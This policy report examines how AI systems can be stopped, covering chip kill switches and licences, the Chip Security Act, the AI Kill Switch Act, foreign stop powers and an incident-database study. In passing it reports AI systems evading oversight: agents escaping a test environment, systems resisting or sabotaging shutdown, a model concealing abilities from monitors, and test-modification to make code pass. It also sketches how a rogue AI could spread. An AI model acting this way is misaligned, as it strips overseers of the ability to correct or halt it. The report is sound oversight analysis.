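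A small switch is easier to verify than a large one. A general-purpose protected mode involves much of the processor and its firmware, whereas Petrie's signature circuit is tiny. Engineers could plausibly prove that the circuit never accepts an invalid licence, and AI should make the proof easier. But a proof about the design would not protect against an attacker who physically disturbs the circuit or a factory that builds a different one.

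### False stops, lost keys and coercion

Someone who stole a key could keep unauthorised chips running in a licence system, or shut down other people's chips in Forzani's design, which stops a chip when a signal arrives. Even without a key, an attacker might stop licensed chips by blocking their renewals. Wrongly stopping chips in either way could interrupt every business that uses them.

Losing a key could be worse than having it stolen. Petrie's chips contain a permanent public key, so if the authoriser lost the matching private key and had no backup, every chip would eventually halt for good. If someone broke the underlying cryptography, owners would have to replace the hardware. Mixing several kinds of security block, as Petrie suggests, doesn't protect against a lost key if every block has to work.

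A government could also order the authoriser to use the switch. The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models from every customer, even though the company disagreed with the reason. A chip switch under one country's control would extend this power to models and programs that other companies and governments run on their own hardware. Ansari considers this the main objection to remote shutdown and says better engineering cannot remove it.

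Proponents suggest dividing the power. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues in which all or a majority of a chosen group of governments would have to approve a licence. The table compares three rules, assuming that each key-holder has a 5 per cent chance of having its key stolen and a separate 5 per cent chance of being unable or unwilling to sign.

| Who must sign | Chance that thieves can issue licences | Chance that no licence can be issued |
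|---|---|---|
| A single key-holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 23% |

A majority rule is much safer in both directions, whereas requiring unanimity lets any one government stop everybody's chips. These figures assume that the five governments are independent. If they all store their keys in the same product, or four of them depend on the fifth for their defence, the real risk is much higher, as with common-cause failures in industrial safety systems. No prototype exists for shared control of training runs, and Ansari lists basic open questions, including who chooses the key-holders and what happens when one doesn't respond.

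### Nvidia, China and the Clipper chip

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that a kill switch built into a chip would be a single point of failure for hackers and hostile states to exploit, whereas good security uses several layers so that no one flaw is disastrous. He compared a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and distinguished the switch from a phone's remote-wipe function, which the phone's owner controls.

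Nvidia had commercial reasons to make this argument. On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, but Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from buying the H20. The lawmakers' proposal alone had damaged trust, although nobody had publicly shown that the chip contained a tracker or a switch.

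Both sides cite the Clipper chip, which the US government proposed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government would have kept a copy of each chip's key so that it could listen in with legal authority. Reber presents the chip as proof that built-in government access weakens security. CNAS also criticises it, but argues that a well-designed mechanism needs neither secret monitoring nor a back door. It gives the example of Apple's Secure Enclave, which blocks unauthorised firmware and operating systems while protecting the user's privacy.

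Proponents also favour open designs that anyone can inspect. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing the guarantee processor on open-source security hardware such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. This would answer one complaint about Clipper, whose encryption method was secret. Dividing the keys is a less complete answer, because the plan to split Clipper's keys between two government agencies did little to reassure people who distrusted the government.

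Reber's argument is strongest against a secret switch or one with a single key-holder. An open design with keys held by several governments would address much of that argument, but someone other than the owner would still control the switch. Customers who object may buy chips elsewhere. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study that found very strict export controls can backfire by speeding up a rival's chip development, and a compulsory off switch could well have the same effect.

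### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill on tracking exported chips, in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) explains that a version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The department could choose which of the bill's tracking methods to require, which include periodic inspections.

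Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean random. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can move chips back beforehand. CNAS describes a similar case in which a smuggler installed 2,400 AI chips in a Malaysian data centre to fool inspectors, then shipped the chips to China.

Location signals use the time a chip takes to answer a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within:

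(300,000 × 0.01)/2 = 1,500 kilometres

A slow network can make the chip seem farther away, but never closer. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The method identifies each chip by a key stored inside it, so it also needs hardware that protects the key from the chip's owner.

In July 2026, lawmakers moved to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing denounced the measures as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Support grew in November after allegations that Nvidia's chief executive had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). On 3 December, the chair of the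 Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

Congress had still not passed the measures that day. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group who put the chance of at least a couple passing at up to 65 per cent.

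## Who may order a stop, and what can keep running after it?

Even a tamper-proof switch stops only the equipment it reaches, and an agent's work usually runs on several companies' equipment. Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent.

| Where the stop acts | Who usually controls it | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's provider | Instructions the model has already issued |
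| Connections to tools and services | The company deploying the agent | The same task, through another tool |
| The server running the harness | The deploying company or a cloud operator | A copy of the harness on another server |
| The servers running the model | The model's provider | The harness and any tool calls in progress |
| The processors | A chip maker or regulator | Work on other processors |
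| The power supply | A data centre or utility | Everything outside the building |

None of these stops reverses what an agent has already done. If it has scheduled 400 payments through a bank, the bank will make them even if the agent has been stopped, unless someone finds and cancels each one. Perez suggests that the law could require a delay before certain actions become final. A bank would hold a transfer before settling it, and a storage service would keep deleted files recoverable for a time. Because delay has drawbacks, he would limit the rule to actions that could do serious harm, with exceptions where waiting is dangerous.

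Stopping everything at once takes cooperation, which perhaps nobody can compel. The Conficker worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, began spreading in November 2008. Antivirus companies, service providers and the organisations that register internet domains had to work together to contain it. A participant quoted by Perez recalled that the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez found no law that obliges the companies behind an agent to help one another stop it.

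### Copies of a model

A developer can't switch off a downloadable model once other people have copies, and copying is quick. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, two terabytes of weights would take:

(2,000,000,000,000 × 8)/10,000,000,000 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

Running the copy is harder. Two terabytes would fill the memory of 25 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes each. A model of that size needs a data centre or a well-equipped server room, which authorities have some chance of finding. Many smaller models, though, run on a single personal computer.

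To shut down a rogue system, authorities would first have to find the hardware it runs on, for example by tracing its internet address. Barnett and colleagues warn that this may be effectively impossible if many copies run on personal computers or a network of hijacked machines.

They therefore also suggest measures that don't depend on finding every copy. Cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms could verify their customers, which would make it harder for a rogue system to rent computers, move money or hire people. Stock markets, power grids and supply chains could have circuit breakers that keep one failure from spreading. These measures would help whatever caused the failure, so they are worth having even if no AI system ever spreads this way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that many catastrophic scenarios depend on capabilities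 that nobody has yet demonstrated.

### RAND's three last resorts

If a rogue AI had already spread around the world, governments would have few options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examined three that a government could, in principle, carry out alone and at short notice. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none was reliable and that all three involved great uncertainty, severe obstacles to their use and catastrophic collateral damage.

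A government could try to stop an AI by setting off a nuclear weapon far above the ground. The explosion would produce a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which can damage power lines and electronics over a wide area. In 1962, a US test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out some street lights in Hawaii, roughly 1,400 kilometres away, but most of the islands' electrical equipment kept working. Such a pulse would also hit hospitals, water supplies and the computers the government needed to organise a response.

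Another option is a global internet shutdown. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks and has no central switch. Egypt's government was able to cut off most of its own country for five days in 2011 because a handful of providers carried nearly all the traffic. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. A worldwide shutdown would cost vastly more. Copies of an AI would also keep running inside each disconnected data centre, although they could no longer coordinate with copies elsewhere.

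The third option is a specialised AI tool that people would deploy against the rogue system. This means releasing another program onto other people's computers, which can cause disruption even though the option sounds the least destructive. In 2003, somebody released a worm called Welchia that removed an earlier worm, Blaster, from infected machines. Its traffic disrupted other networks, including Air Canada's check-in systems.

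A head of government with little time and poor information would probably have to decide whether to use any of these. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise on this problem. Participants played senior US officials who had to interpret a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and recommend a response.

### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

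Most harm from AI so far has been far less dramatic, and Perez studied how often anyone stopped the systems involved. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He developed his method on 80 incidents, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. They judged whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, had stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez settled disagreements using rules he had written before applying them to the whole set, and decided the cases involving agents or physical harm himself. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213.

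In 972 of these, or 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Perez doesn't count a withdrawal after the harm is complete as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall withdrew its robots within days, which was too late to count.

Institutions made most of the stops in the other 241 incidents. Companies and other private organisations made 76, government agencies 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Only 32 stops came from technical cut-offs that worked while the harm was happening, the closest thing to a kill switch.

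In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, somebody had a usable way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but people lacked either the legal authority to use existing means or a technology that someone would have had to build. The table divides these 632 first by type of harm and then by type of system.

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
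|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that only produce an output | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic systems | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Perez uses COMPAS, a program that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend, as an example of missing authority. US courts kept using it for years after critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, because no institution had the job of suspending it. The mall robot is an example of missing technology because it couldn't detect the child in time.

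The result for agentic systems rests on only 35 incidents, so the true share where authority was missing could be anywhere from about 6 to 29 per cent. Perez also uses "agentic" for any system that acts over several steps with little supervision, which includes self-driving cars. Of the 30 cases where technology was missing, 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and only 6 software agents. The study therefore provides little evidence about the agents that companies now use to write code or handle email. A system appeared to resist a stop in only two of the 1,213 incidents. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept raising a political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

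The classifications are also uncertain. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80 per cent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was possible in only 60 per cent. There is no agreement figure for the choice between missing authority and missing technology. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed five. He also counted deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, even though no technology can reliably screen out such material in advance. A different rule would classify many informational harms as cases of missing technology.

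The database overrepresents failures, because a stop that quietly prevents harm may never make the news, so the 80 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often stops fail. The contrast between physical and other harms is more reliable because it is large and plausible, since a court order can take down a website but can't make a car brake in time.

### Dangerous stops and reluctant operators

People may have good reason not to press a stop button. An emergency stop on an escalator can throw riders off balance, so Washington's transit authority, according to Perez, at first avoided publicising its stop buttons for fear of pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator. After the death at Davis station in 2026, the Boston authority ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a second rider that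 July, someone stopped it within about two minutes.

Stopping an AI system can also come too late to prevent the main harm. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent that manages a country's electricity diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants, which take days to recover. He therefore argues that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to maintain a minimum service without AI, such as sorting patients by urgency or authorising payments. Existing US rules for these sectors require plans for emergencies and recovery, but not the ability to work without AI.

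Without such a fallback, operators are likely to hesitate, and the hesitation may be rational for them. Suppose that stopping a system would cost a company $10 million, and that an alert has a 5 per cent chance of being the first sign of $400 million in harm, mostly to other people. The expected harm is:

0.05 × $400 million = $20 million

Stopping is better for society. But if the company expects to pay only a quarter of the damage, its own expected loss from carrying on is $5 million, so it saves money by ignoring the alert. The stakes are higher when essential institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that these institutions may then fail together, and that a single shutdown may disrupt them all at once.

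People can be reluctant to order a stop even when the rules are clear. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing when their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots with the training, the authority and a working aircraft did so in only about 3 per cent of unstable approaches.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill before the US House of Representatives, would let the government order a stop when a company hesitates. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026.

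The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others, through a hosted service for example, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems for personal, academic or non-commercial use only are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require covered companies to be able to do four things:

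1. stop inference, meaning stop the model from producing outputs
2. end users' access to the system
3. suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
4. shut the system down

Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. Sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut down is one such incident, even if nobody is hurt. The wording doesn't specify who interferes, so it could cover an employee as well as an AI system. The other kinds are loss of control, a system concealing its abilities or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage.

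The Secretary could order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown, after determining that a covered incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify compliance through an audit, inspection or other review. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would remain in force during that review. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days.

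A company that violated the law would face a penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. At the higher rate, a company whose system brings in $500 million a year would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days. A company whose system brings in $50 billion a year makes about $137 million a day, so it could defy an order and still keep most of its revenue. The government could also sue, which might put more pressure on a company that large than the fine would.

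### What the bill leaves open

The House bill lists what a company must be able to do, but not how it must do it. It doesn't require the shutdown mechanism to be fail-safe, regularly tested, or separate from networks the AI can reach. It also sets no standard for tamper resistance, whereas the EU's new machinery regulation requires manufacturers to protect safety software against corruption. A company could perhaps comply with a page of administrator controls that relied on accounts an AI agent might take over.

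Leaving such details out of a statute may be reasonable, since technology changes faster than laws and the Secretary could add requirements by rule. But the bill calls only for voluntary standards on how to shut a system down. They would be due after 180 days, three months after the deadline for requiring companies to have the capability.

Downloadable models are another gap. When updating the definitions, the Secretary would have to consider how developers release weights, but no rule could give a developer control over other people's copies.

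The bill might not have covered the OpenAI intrusion that became public two days before the bill was introduced. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and that the intrusion began inside a test. One of the models was also unreleased, and the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's critics could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the test was no longer controlled once the agents had left that environment. A court might have to decide. If the exclusion did apply, the bill would give the government no power to stop a test after its agents had escaped.

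### Stop powers in other countries

Perez examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop. Three of the seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, provide for stopping an AI system in operation. None of the 40 covers the servers, processors or power supply that AI systems run on. The table compares the EU, South Korean and Vietnamese requirements with the US bill.

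| Law or bill | Who must be able to stop the system | Who may order or make the stop | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | Companies with large commercial models | The Secretary of Homeland Security | After a covered incident |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Providers, who must build in the means | The person overseeing the system, or the company using it | When the user company has reason to see a risk |
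| South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Nobody; a minister may recommend the function | The head of any central government agency | To prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers | Developers, providers or a state agency | After a serious incident |

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires a "stop button" for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. The button must halt the system in a safe state, which the act doesn't define. No public authority may press it. The company using a risky system must suspend it, and relies heavily on the provider's instructions to recognise the risk. For general-purpose models, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever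 is higher.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

In South Korea, agency heads can demand an emergency shutdown, and whoever receives the demand must comply unless there is good cause not to. But the law doesn't require anyone to build a shutdown function, so an order could go to a company that has no means of carrying it out. A newer Korean law, in force since January 2026, funds research into how to implement such a function. Perez doubts that a power shared by every central agency would work in a real emergency, because nobody has clear responsibility for using it.

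California and New York laws require developers to report serious incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. Neither law gives the office that receives the report any power to stop the model. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. The bill would also have required them to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

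### Arguments over a government off switch

Supporters want a legal guarantee that a stop is possible. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no current law ensures that companies can shut down their most powerful models. Lieu also wants the government to have clear authority and a process for using it. The June 2026 withdrawal of Anthropic's models supports Lieu's point, because the government can evidently already force a stop but had to use export controls designed for another purpose. Anthropic objected to that order but accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process.

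Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The House bill specifies who, but it defines loss of control broadly, to include any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. An AI model that modifies a test to make its code pass could arguably qualify, which would give the Secretary a reason to intervene against almost any large developer. The main safeguard is that orders must be proportionate, but a company would have to follow an excessive order while it appealed.

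The power may also be too slow. The Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but AI agents can do serious damage within hours. A company with a working stop and a clear rule for using it will nearly always be faster. A government order is more useful when the company knows about the danger and refuses to act.

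Government orders would also need a secure way to prove who sent them, and the bill doesn't provide one. In a case Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights to a stranger who had only changed his display name to match the owner's.

Perez supports emergency powers but would define them differently. Perez would let an agency act to avert serious and imminent harm, without waiting for a completed incident, and send orders to cloud companies and model hosts as well as developers. Each order would have to give reasons, specify which activity to stop, set conditions for restarting and expire after a short period unless the agency showed it was still needed. The House bill sets no time limit on orders and no conditions for restarting.

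In late November 2026, the bill was still in the House Committee on Homeland Security, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January. Otherwise, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.
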